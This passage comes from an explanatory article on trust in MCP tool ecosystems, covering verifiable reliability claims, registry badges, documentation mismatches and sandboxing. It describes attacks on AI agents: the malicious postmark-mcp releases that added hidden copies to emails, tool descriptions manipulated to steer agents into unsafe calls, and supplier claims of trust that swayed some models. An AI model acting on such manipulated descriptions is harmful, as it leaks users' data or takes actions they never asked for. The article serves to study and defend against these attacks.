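A supplier who pays for better quality gains nothing, because callers still expect 73.5%. Suppliers therefore have a reason to stop paying, and the average drops towards 55%.

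Mittal proposes that suppliers replace "I summarize indemnification clauses" with a claim that others can check, such as 91% reliability on a named benchmark, with the date, number of samples, software version and expiry date. Callers would set test tasks with known answers or rely on an outside evaluator who publishes a reproducible transcript. Callers would also share a record of past results, and a new software version would invalidate the old evidence.

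These measures work if c > g, where, in Mittal's notation, c is the cost of keeping up a false claim and g is the gain from it. In the example above, g is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 if the benefit to a supplier rises in step with its perceived reliability.

Mittal supports the argument with proofs and a simulation. When claims cost nothing, the share of simulated suppliers who invested in quality fell from half to almost none. When deception cost 1.5 times what it earned, the share settled at 58%. The simulation used no real tools or language models, and Mittal chose the reliability figures, so it illustrates the theory without testing it. How much deception would cost in a real network is unknown.

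Mittal concedes that an evaluator could collude with a supplier or choose flattering tests, and that some abilities are hard to test reproducibly. Using version changes to cancel old evidence is also unreliable, because a supplier can replace the software without changing the version number. Callers would then have to detect the change through their own tests.

Even a reliable tool may do more than its description says. The harmful releases of `postmark-mcp` delivered each email to the right person, so they could have scored perfectly on a benchmark for sending email.

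### Could a "verified" badge mislead?

A registry might check a publisher's domain and then put a "verified" badge on that publisher's tools, which users could easily take to mean that the tools are safe. A badge showing that a tool's code matches its description would be more informative but sometimes wrong. If a registry gave this badge to every tool that Shi and colleagues' program cleared, about 1 in 40 of the badged tools would have a mismatch, judging by their hand-labeled sample.

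The experiments on tool choice described earlier used claims in the supplier's own text. None showed a model or a user a registry's badge, so they did not test whether a badge leads to over-trust. The claims of trust they did test strongly swayed some models and had no effect on others.

Data from Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that trusting a server because it is official would sometimes be a mistake. Only 17 of the 41 servers in the "Official" category (41%) fully matched their documentation, compared with 52% of all servers. This is a small group, and the figures don't show how users treat official servers.

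Researchers could fairly easily test whether a badge's wording affects approvals. They could show people the same risky tool call with no badge, with "Verified", or with "Publisher's domain checked, code not reviewed", and count how many approve it. If the longer wording led to more refusals, registries would have a good reason to use it.

### Limits that don't depend on labels

MCP's maintainers write on the Model Context Protocol blog that safety guarantees belong in "deterministic controls" such as sandboxes and network rules, rather than in annotations. The same reasoning applies to descriptions. A tool with no network access can't upload a file, regardless of its description and even if a reviewer missed the upload code.

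Many systems don't have such limits yet. According to *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a basic weakness of MCP hosts is that they don't isolate tools from one another or restrict each tool's privileges.

Supporters of labels argue that a host needs information to decide which limits to apply. Network rules show which tools can send data, but not which ones return untrusted text. A company's own developers can label those that do. The maintainers agree, writing that annotations from a company's internal servers "can drive policy". They disagree with supporters of more labels mainly about labels from strangers.

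Several kinds of check can also work together. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) combined integrity checks on tool descriptions, a second model to detect suspicious meaning, and runtime limits on the agent. Manipulated descriptions led to unsafe calls in up to 36% of trials without these defences and 15% with all of them. The researchers altered only the tools' descriptions, not their behaviour, so the experiment doesn't cover harmful code behind an innocent description.

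Access limits are weakest against harm that a tool can do with permissions it needs. An email tool, for example, needs permission to send email. The hidden copies from `postmark-mcp` were part of messages that users had asked it to send, so a rule that let it contact only the email service would not have stopped them. A narrower rule could compare each message's recipients with those the user approved, but a developer would have to write such a rule for each kind of tool.
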